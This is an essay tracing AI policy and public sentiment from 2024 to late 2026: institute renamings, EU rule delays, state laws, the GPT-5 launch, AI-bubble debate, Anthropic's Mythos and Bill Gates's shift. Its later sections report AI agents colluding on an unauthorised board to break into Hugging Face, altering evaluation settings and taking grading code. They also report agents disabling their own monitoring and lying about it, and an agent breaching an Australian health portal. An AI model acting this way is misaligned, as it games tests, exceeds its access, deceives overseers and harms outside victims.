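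The revocation ended less than the headlines suggested. *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reviews the consequences. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring developers to report on their largest models. Biden's officials had almost fifteen months to turn his instruction into a lasting regulation, but the rule was still a draft when Trump stopped it. The US AI Safety Institute survived because the department had created it under its own older powers. Trump also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise its guidance on how agencies use AI. The version issued in April 2025 kept extra checks for uses that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

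France hosted the next summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. President Emmanuel Macron promoted €109 billion of planned investment in French AI. About 60 countries signed a closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. British officials complained that the statement contained too little about national security, so their refusal did not mean they had stopped worrying about dangerous models.

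That same week Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected its focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. Fortune (2025) reported that the government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, while the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that it had focused on security from the start. Hogarth's claim is only partly right, since the 2023 plans had included AI's effects on society. The institute still covered the more speculative dangers. In a ministerial statement published by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

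Britain retreated on legislation. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill.

The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that Lutnick wanted it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons, and to oppose burdensome regulation abroad. It stayed inside NIST and remained the main contact for companies that wanted the government to test their models, according to NIST (2025). The White House's AI Action Plan then assigned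 CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, dates the plan to 23 July 2025.

| Created in 2023 | Result | What changed by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Kept, partly narrowed | More companies wrote them. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk and said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without any |
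| US reporting duties | Ended | Trump revoked the order before the permanent rule was final |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Renamed, narrowed | Became the AI Security Institute and gave up work on bias |
| US AI Safety Institute | Renamed, narrowed | Became CAISI and concentrated on national security |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Kept | Began to apply in August 2025 |
| Safety summits | Kept, renamed | Paris hosted an "Action" summit and New Delhi an "Impact" summit |
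| International scientific report led by Bengio | Kept | His team published full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 |

Both countries therefore kept most of the expertise they had built since Bletchley. The American government's main loss was its legal power to demand information, and CAISI came to depend on companies' cooperation, as the British institute had from the start.

Almost all of this happened before August 2025, so it cannot have been a response to disappointment with the technology. It also required few people to change their minds. Trump had promised during the election campaign to revoke Biden's order, and voters elected him.

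### Europe postpones its rules for high-risk uses

The European Union changed course more slowly, partly because it had passed a law and could undo it only by passing another. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several technology laws, on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Commission wanted to reduce the cost of regulation for European companies. Companies also needed technical standards that spelled out how to comply with the AI Act, and the organisations writing them were running late.

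National governments gave the AI part of the package final approval on 29 June 2026, according to the law firm CMS (2026). The EU published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the largest group of postponed duties would have begun to apply. The table combines the final dates with those in itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*, which set out the political agreement reached before the vote.

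| Duties | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems used in areas such as hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking images, audio and video as AI-generated | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause. The amendment also added bans on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent and on those that produce child sexual abuse material. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, says both bans start on 2 December 2026.

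Legislators kept the rules for general-purpose models, including frontier models, on schedule but delayed protections for job applicants and borrowers by sixteen months. Some critics of the 2023 pause letter had feared that talk of extinction would overshadow present harms, though they had not predicted this split in timing. The attention given to frontier models did not obviously cause the delay, because the rules for hiring and credit applied to many more companies and depended more heavily on the unfinished standards.

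### New American laws in a year of deregulation

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The ban was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and David Sacks, the White House's special adviser on AI, supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year ban with exemptions for certain state laws, but the deal collapsed during the final night of voting, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

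On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. Senators agreed less than the margin suggests, since even Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once the deal had failed. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Senator Maria Cantwell defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, and frontier models were not the main issue in the vote. But the vote left states free to regulate those models too, and two states soon did.

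After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on regulating frontier AI. They reported in June 2025 and recommended more transparency from developers. Wiener built many of their ideas into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. The new law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. It does not require outside audits or a way to shut models down, and it omits the earlier bill's provisions on liability for catastrophes. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation.

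New York followed a similar path. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a clause that would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's law, and she signed it in December. Days earlier, Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

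These laws are evidence that governments were still interested in safety, since they gave states legal powers over frontier developers that the states had not had in 2023. But the states weakened their bills before passing them. The final versions let officials learn about dangerous models but not block a release, which shows how far the politics had moved since 2024.

### Disappointment with GPT-5

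OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation and several delays. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* (2025) describes how usage limits and misleading graphs spoiled the launch. Within two days Sacks declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. On 12 August The New Yorker published *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* (2025), in which the computer scientist Cal Newport presented GPT-5 as the latest sign that progress on large language models had stalled.

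Part of the problem was that GPT-5 was a collection of models, and software called a router decided whether each question went to a fast model or to a "reasoning" model, which took more computing time to answer. The router did not work properly at first, and the fast model had improved much less than the reasoning one, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), pointed out that GPT-5 came first in one independent ranking in its most thorough mode but below the older GPT-4.1 in its quickest. Two people could therefore ask "GPT-5" the same question and form opposite impressions of AI progress.

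Many users also missed the warmer manner of the previous model, GPT-4o, a complaint that had little to do with ability. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, quotes a user who said they had lost their "only friend overnight".

Even at its best, GPT-5 did not lead on every test. It solved 9.9 per cent of the visual puzzles in a test called ARC-AGI-2, against 16 per cent for Grok 4, a model from Musk's company xAI. Regular users also compared GPT-5 with o3, a strong reasoning model OpenAI had released four months earlier, in April, rather than with GPT-4. The improvement since 2023 was large, but they had already seen most of it. Independent measurements showed that AI could complete increasingly long tasks throughout this period. The evidence was therefore much stronger that GPT-5 had fallen short of OpenAI's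 promises than that AI progress had stalled.

Sacks made a different argument, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) quotes at length. Some people had predicted a rapid take-off, in which one model would improve itself and leave its rivals far behind. Instead, Sacks wrote, the leading models performed about equally well and kept overtaking one another. This was good evidence that no company had achieved a take-off by August 2025, but much weaker evidence about whether all the leading models might become dangerous together. Sacks also acknowledged strong progress and said the situation could change.

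### What the 95 per cent figure measured

Later that month the business press widely covered *The GenAI Divide*, in which Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote that 95 per cent of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI, despite investing $30–40 billion. They worked for NANDA, a project that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and develops ways for AI agents to work together.

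The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. The number seems to come from a chart that separates general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, from tools built for a particular task, such as reviewing contracts. The table shows the chart's percentages as numbers out of 100 organisations.

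| Stage | General chatbots | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated the tool | 80 | 60 |
| Ran a pilot, or trial | 50 | 20 |
| Successfully implemented it | 40 | 5 |

On this reading, 95 organisations out of 100 had not successfully implemented a task-specific tool, but 80 of those 95 had never tried one out. Of the 20 that ran a pilot, five succeeded, a rate of 25 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for general chatbots. The chart therefore does not support the popular headline that 95 per cent of AI pilots fail. Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, adds that it is unclear whether all the chart's percentages refer to the same group of organisations. Elsewhere, Challapally and colleagues made a different claim, that 5 per cent of "integrated AI pilots" were earning millions.

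The definition of success also varied. Next to the chart, a task-specific tool counted as successful if users or executives said it had caused a "marked and sustained" improvement in productivity or profit. A company with modest gains would therefore count as a failure, even though its return was not zero. In the appendix, success meant moving beyond a pilot with measurable targets. The researchers assessed returns six months after the pilot, which they acknowledge may be too soon for complicated systems.

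The sample was too small to support a precise number, since five per cent of 52 organisations is two or three. If three had succeeded in a random sample, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1 to 16 per cent. This sample was not random, because it depended on who agreed to talk, and the researchers described the figures only as "directionally accurate".

Raynovich reported that Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, had read the report several times without finding the source of the 95 per cent figure, and had urged NANDA to publish its data or retract the report. Both sides had commercial interests. Challapally and colleagues recommended AI agents that learn from experience, and named NANDA's own technology as part of the infrastructure for them. Raynovich's firm was building a database of companies' AI projects that, by his own account, favoured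 successful ones.

The report does contain useful evidence for a narrower claim, that few of the organisations studied had turned specialised AI tools into large, measurable gains in the first half of 2025. But employees at more than 90 per cent of the companies surveyed regularly used personal chatbot accounts for work, which helps explain how AI could be useful to many people without showing up in companies' financial results. One lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a tool for analysing contracts, but she preferred drafting with ChatGPT.

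### From a headline to a bubble

Shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and other companies linked to AI fell in the week after the report came out. In *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, Kahn (2025) saw the sell-off as a sign that investors were looking for a reason to sell. Earlier surveys had reached similar conclusions without moving the market. For example, the consulting firm Capgemini had found in 2023 that 88 per cent of AI pilots never reached production.

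The report was more critical of the technology than Kahn suggested in arguing that it blamed companies' use of AI instead. Challapally and colleagues did say that model quality was not the main obstacle, but they also complained that most AI tools could not remember feedback or adapt to a company's work. Users in their survey ranked poor output as the second most common barrier.

The other supposed trigger was a remark by Altman, who told reporters that investors "as a whole" were overexcited about AI. He also called AI the most important thing to happen in a very long time, and said OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres. These views are compatible, because a bubble means that investors are paying more for companies than their eventual profits can justify, not that the technology is unimportant. The internet, for example, kept growing after internet shares crashed in 2000.

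In October 2025 the Bank of England warned that the risk of a sharp fall in share prices had increased and that technology companies focused on AI looked expensive. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, compared share valuations with those of the internet boom. Both were commenting on share prices, which could be too high even if AI was still improving.

### How the case for a correction held up

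The best argument for a correction rested on the companies' finances rather than on GPT-5 or the 95 per cent figure. In November 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI expected to end the year with annualised revenue (current monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) of more than $20 billion. He also said it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, or almost nine times its revenue. Suppliers were also investing in their customers. Nvidia had announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would fill its data centres with Nvidia's chips. If demand was lower than expected, both companies could suffer at once.

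There was real demand for OpenAI's product. Kahn reported in August 2025 that the company had recently taken in $1 billion in a single month for the first time, and Roytburg put ChatGPT's users at 700 million a week. But the company was losing money, and even after talk of a bubble had given way to renewed alarm, it was still uncertain whether customers would ever pay enough to cover the cost of building AI.

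Critics of the industry were also right that executives had promised too much. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport contrasted GPT-5 with Altman's claim that AI could rival a job seeker with a PhD. But his suggestion that progress had stalled looked wrong by late 2026, when AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The complaint about costly rules was stronger in Europe than in California. Europe's duties for high-risk systems would have applied to many ordinary employers and manufacturers before the standards were ready, and a delay gave them time to learn what compliance required. The main duties in California's SB 53 applied only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and several of them had been publishing safety frameworks since 2023. For those companies, the main new cost was the risk of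 a fine for breaking their own published rules.

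## The return of alarm in 2026

In August 2025 investors sold AI shares because they feared the technology would earn too little. By February 2026 they were selling software shares, worried that AI would become capable enough to take business from software companies. Over the next ten months the alarm spread from stock markets to governments, and people disagreed about how to interpret most of the events that caused it.

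| 2026 | What happened | What people said about it |
|---|---|---|
| February | Large American software companies lost about $830 billion in market value in six trading days | AI would soon replace their products, and then office workers |
| April | Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model skilled at hacking, only to selected organisations | It was a serious warning, or clever marketing |
| June | The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models | Washington was improvising |
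| July | AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI called it a "warning shot"; California later called it foreseeable |
| August to October | OpenAI twice paused some of its work on advanced models | OpenAI promised stricter safety rules |
| November | Democrats won both houses of Congress | AI mattered in the campaign but decided few votes |

### Falling software shares and two essays

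On 30 January Anthropic released plug-ins that let its workplace assistant, Claude Cowork, handle specialised tasks in fields such as law and finance. On Tuesday 3 February, shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns a large legal database, and the online legal service LegalZoom each fell more than 15 per cent, according to Zahn (2026), in *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*. Reuters reported in *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026) that large American software and services companies had lost about $830 billion in total by Wednesday 4 February, less than the figure in its headline.

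The plug-ins explain only part of the fall. The companies' share index fell nearly 13 per cent over six trading days, but less than 5 percentage points of that came on the Tuesday and Wednesday. The slide had started two days before Anthropic released the plug-ins, and the index had peaked in October. JPMorgan's head of software research called it an "illogical leap" to think that one plug-in would replace all the software that companies depend on.

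About a week later Matt Shumer, who runs an AI writing company, posted an essay called "Something Big Is Happening". A shortened version, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), compared the moment to February 2020, when few people had noticed the approaching pandemic. Shumer described telling an AI model what app he wanted, leaving for four hours and returning to find it built and tested. He argued that people in law, finance and medicine would soon have the same experience, and that retraining would not help much because AI was also improving at the jobs they might move to. Fortune (2026) reported 85 million views by the end of the month.

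Shumer cited the fall in software shares as evidence, so his essay cannot have caused it. His own experience was good evidence about programming, but for law he relied mainly on one managing partner's account. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agreed with Shumer that AI could finish long, complex tasks at record speed, but called his tone and other conclusions irresponsible.

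Another essay is more likely to have moved the market. On Sunday 22 February Citrini Research, a financial newsletter, published a fictional account of 2028 in which AI agents replace office workers, who then stop spending. In 1964 the Triple Revolution group had feared the same chain of events. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reports that the Dow Jones share index fell about 800 points the next day, and that shares in several software companies named in the essay fell more than 9 per cent. The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal accusing Citrini of ignoring basic macroeconomics, according to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

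Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) lists cheaper Chinese competition and fear of a bubble among the causes of earlier sell-offs. Because investors sold for such contradictory reasons, share prices were a poor guide to what AI could do.

### Anthropic holds back a model

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks, the company had used it to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in an operating system known for its security for 27 years.

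Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could then repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. The company offered up to $100 million of free use and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

No law required Anthropic to hold the model back. But the company kept developing such models, and in February it had said it would slow down only if its rivals took verifiable measures. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Anthropic (June 2026) explained in "Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5" that safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model.

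### How much of the warning was right?

An attacker needs to find a flaw and then write code to exploit it. Anthropic claimed that Mythos was far better than earlier models at both. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looked at the two abilities separately and found much better public evidence of improvement in writing exploits than in finding flaws.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some sceptics considered just as good, was about 3 months ahead. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos that was weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received, which caused part of the confusion.

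The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws rose to about 2.4 times their 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic and OpenAI were paying for much more searching at the same time, so older models might have found many of the same flaws if run for as long. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The program's lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos did better than earlier AI tools. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's main advantages in searching were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

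An outside evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks that take many steps. Quinn reported for the technology site Digit that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Epoch AI notes that Mythos completed one of the institute's simulations in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed each time.

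Some critics thought Anthropic was advertising. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained that outsiders could not test the model. The founder of a security company showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* concludes that Mythos was real but "also, in part, theatre". Even Rob Wiblin, a podcaster who had made an alarmed video about the model, later called himself "50/50" on whether people had overstated its abilities, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*.

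Anthropic stood to gain from calling Mythos too dangerous to release, because the claim was impressive publicity and the company planned to charge its partners once their free use ran out. But it also gave up sales to everyone else, and much of the evidence about exploits came from tests that it did not run. Although the sceptics were right that recognising a publicised flaw did not require Mythos, Anthropic was right about exploits, the more dangerous part of its claim.

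### Derek Thompson stops expecting a bubble

Nine days after the Mythos announcement, the journalist Derek Thompson wrote in *The AI Vibe Shift Has Officially Arrived* (2026) that he had changed his mind about AI's finances. He recalled that it was easy to argue in 2025 that AI was a bubble. Spending on chips, data centres and electricity was the largest private infrastructure project in history, and many smaller ones, such as nineteenth-century railways, had ended in a crash.

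By April 2026, customers wanted more computing power than cloud companies could supply. Thompson therefore dropped the comparison with railways and used electricity in the early twentieth century instead. The builders of electrical systems struggled to keep up with demand but still created large financial and political problems.

Thompson had changed his mind about demand for AI, which is a separate question from whether AI will do good. In the same article, he described AI companies moving from speed to "paranoid caution". More capable models can explain both changes, because they attract more customers and can do more damage.

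But a shortage doesn't rule out a bubble. It means customers want more computing power than they can buy at current prices. If those prices don't cover the cost of supplying it, a company can sell everything it has and still lose money. Thompson was careful to say that AI was not a bubble "for now".

### Who could use Mythos?

American officials learned about Mythos before the public did. The Next Web reports that Anthropic briefed the Commerce Department and the federal cybersecurity agency, and that the National Security Agency received access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met White House officials on 17 April as the administration sought wider access to the model. But The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the White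 House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access, citing security and limited computing power.

A group convened by the Bank of England said on 22 April that Britain's financial sector was "prepared" for such models, according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). But iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model* reports that, six weeks after Mythos first caused concern, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said British banks still could not use it to check their own systems. He said Anthropic was willing to share it and suggested that the delay was in Washington.

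European Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the US government had blocked at least some of Anthropic's attempts to give more users access, and that Anthropic would not give foreign governments access without its approval. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency still had no access on 1 July.

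Because of the British government's earlier investment, the AI Security Institute had tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023 and could test Mythos without first hiring a team. But British banks needed access to the model to find their own weaknesses, and that access depended on Anthropic and the White House. The EU had a similar problem, because its rules required developers to test and document their models but not to give public agencies a model to use for defence.

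### Washington improvises

In late May the White House invited AI executives to the signing of an executive order on advanced models, then abruptly postponed it. Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, begins by praising the removal of constraints on developers.

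The order lets the government examine a powerful new model for up to 30 days before its developer gives it to other trusted partners. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) notes that the May draft had allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The law firm Alston & Bird explains that the scheme is voluntary and that the order disclaims any authority to create a licensing system.

Ten days later, the government went much further. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that models already on sale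 carried the same risks.

The government relaxed the controls about two and a half weeks later, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide, according to Fortune (2026).

Export controls were a poor tool for this problem, because American criminals could also have exploited any dangerous weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. The order also shut out allies that were using Mythos to find flaws in important systems. In a memorandum a week earlier, the president had insisted that no company should be able to cut off AI systems that American forces depended on.

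Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the order "baffling", because the same government had loosened controls on selling advanced chips to China. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" for provoking it. Two days before the order, Amodei had asked for binding rules, including mandatory testing by qualified outsiders, but the order had no established procedure behind it.

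Just Security points out that Trump had scrapped Biden's scheme for collecting developers' safety test results. That probably made little difference, since Anthropic had briefed the Commerce Department voluntarily and Biden's order had never let officials stop a model. In June the government had information about Anthropic's models and found a legal power it could use, but it had no plan setting out what evidence would justify withdrawing a model, who would decide, and how allies could keep their defences running.

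### The break-in at Hugging Face

The Mythos warning was about what attackers might do. In July, OpenAI's own agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, described the attack in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

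METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers. According to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in "AI #195" (November 2026), on 19 July five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

This evidence does not point to a plan to damage Hugging Face. That is only partly reassuring, because hundreds of agents attacked an outside company while pursuing an ordinary goal, information about a test. The event also fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than anything else in the year's debate, because it was sudden and had an identifiable victim.

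### What company rules caught and missed

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results ("OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...", Axios, August 2026). The company paused again from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models ("Managing frontier AI risk", OpenAI, November 2026).

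These pauses were much smaller than the one the 2023 open letter had called for, since each lasted two weeks or less and applied to one company. The second pause could mean that the first round of repairs had failed, that OpenAI had become quicker to stop when something went wrong, or both.

Company safety rules worked best for deciding whether to release a model. Anthropic noticed Mythos's hacking ability before the public could use it. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so a rule about which models to release could not have prevented it. OpenAI needed to keep its agents isolated and notice when they were not, but it failed to do so in time.

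Fortune's "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents..." (October 2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Many therefore came before the Hugging Face break-in, much as the failure at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant came before Three Mile Island. The dates don't show whether OpenAI recognised the incidents in time to act.

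Four days later OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. ABC News reported in "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring" (October 2026) that the company had no satisfying explanation. Such cases are especially worrying because companies rely on monitoring to detect other misbehavior by their agents.

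OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers around them. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company also requires a review before staff can use a research model, and another before release. It has introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough.

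These rules are more specific than the 2023 frameworks and cover the period before release, when the July break-in happened, but OpenAI still wrote them itself.

In October, Anthropic also replaced its original access system with three tiers for qualified security professionals and moved members of Project Glasswing into one of them. More defenders could now apply to use its strongest models with fewer restrictions, but Anthropic still decided who qualified.

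### Illinois, California and Australia

In July, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers when its governor signed Senate Bill 315. California had dropped these audits from its own law. The break-in happened too late to have inspired the Illinois bill, which fits Kingdon's point that useful proposals usually exist before a crisis. The audits begin in 2028, according to "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster, so they will come too late to help with any incident in 2026 or 2027.

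California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The earlier cases that OpenAI published could matter to that argument because they may show what the company knew or could have known. The suit might deter other developers, but the state filed it four months after the attack, too late to help stop it.

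In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the government did not find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the government was planning tougher rules.

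Under the reporting laws in California and New York, a foreign government would not necessarily learn that its own systems were affected. The breach was a small, real example of the gap in international response that Gomez and colleagues had found.

### AI in the midterm elections

Before the congressional elections of 3 November, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses from AI, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to "The 2026 Midterms and AI" by the law firm WilmerHale (November 2026). Democrats won both houses by wide margins.

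"What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" (Transformer, November 2026) judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups that favoured safety rules did well, while those backed by the AI industry did poorly. The article considered strong AI legislation much more likely than before, although Trump would still have to sign it.

The break-in's effect on the election is therefore hard to separate from that of other concerns. The issues WilmerHale lists were closer to voters' daily lives than a failed security test. The break-in's effects are much clearer in OpenAI's new rules and California's lawsuit.

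### Why Bill Gates changed his mind

In 2023 Bill Gates opposed a pause on AI, arguing that it would hold back responsible developers and leave others free to continue. *The Year Ahead* (Gates, 2026), published in January, was still optimistic, although it discussed how to limit the disruption AI might cause. By August Gates was warning that the transition to AI would be one of the most turbulent periods in history.

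In *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*, Gates (2026) argues that the move from farms to offices took generations and created jobs that needed human thinking, but AI can replace the thinking itself. If one company uses AI or robots to cut its prices, he argues, its competitors will have to follow. He also warns that AI will let criminals with little skill do serious harm, and security experts told him that attackers were gaining abilities faster than defenders could fix flaws. He worries that AI companions will replace human relationships, especially for young people.

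Gates had always wanted innovation to move faster, but he concluded that AI's benefits and harms were arriving together and that people needed time to prepare. In his August interview with Fried, he said that neither American party was "very knowledgeable or being thoughtful about this".

His change of mind was smaller than some headlines implied. He had proposed taxing robots for nearly a decade, and he still expected AI to improve health care, farming and education. He would now probably support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide, but he did not expect one, because competition between countries and companies was too strong. In 2023 he had objected to a pause for a similar reason. He had, however, become much more worried about the speed of change and the lack of preparation for it.

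Gates also reversed the sceptics' complaint about marketing. LeCun thought Amodei was exaggerating the danger, while Gates thought other executives were hiding it. He told The New York Times that technology executives were very worried in private but kept quiet because they wanted to raise "the next trillion dollars" (reported in Hutchinson, 2026, *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription*). Some companies may both exaggerate and hide the danger, depending on whether they are talking to investors or governments. Companies' financial interests are a reason to check what they say, but they don't show whether a particular warning is true.

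On 4 December Gates asked the incoming Congress to make AI its highest priority. Gates, in *My open letter to Congress about AI*, calls the usual comparison with personal computers and the internet "totally misleading". Stan (2026), in *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*, lists seven steps for the first 100 days:

1. Lawmakers and their staff should use AI in their own work.
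2. The government should fund trials of AI in public services and keep human help available.
3. One office should direct AI policy across the executive branch.
4. Congress should improve job-market data, start retraining workers and make tax rules favour employment.
5. Developers should share safety evaluations before release and report incidents, and regulators should have powers to enforce the rules.
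6. AI companions that children use should meet federal standards.
7. The country should strengthen its defences against cyber and biological attacks, with an AI-based early warning system.

The fifth step would also have Congress ban companies from releasing sufficiently powerful models in a form that lets users remove the safeguards, according to *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority* (Fried, 2026). This would go well beyond the voluntary order of June. Gates hoped that a series of AI incidents would make the country "wake up", and his letter gave Congress proposals to consider if that happened.

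### Objections to his plan

Gates's August essay proposed taxing robots and AI tokens, the small units of text that AI companies use to measure and charge for use. It also called for new national and international institutions. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told ABC News that Gates had the diagnosis right "but the prescription wrong, at least in some places".

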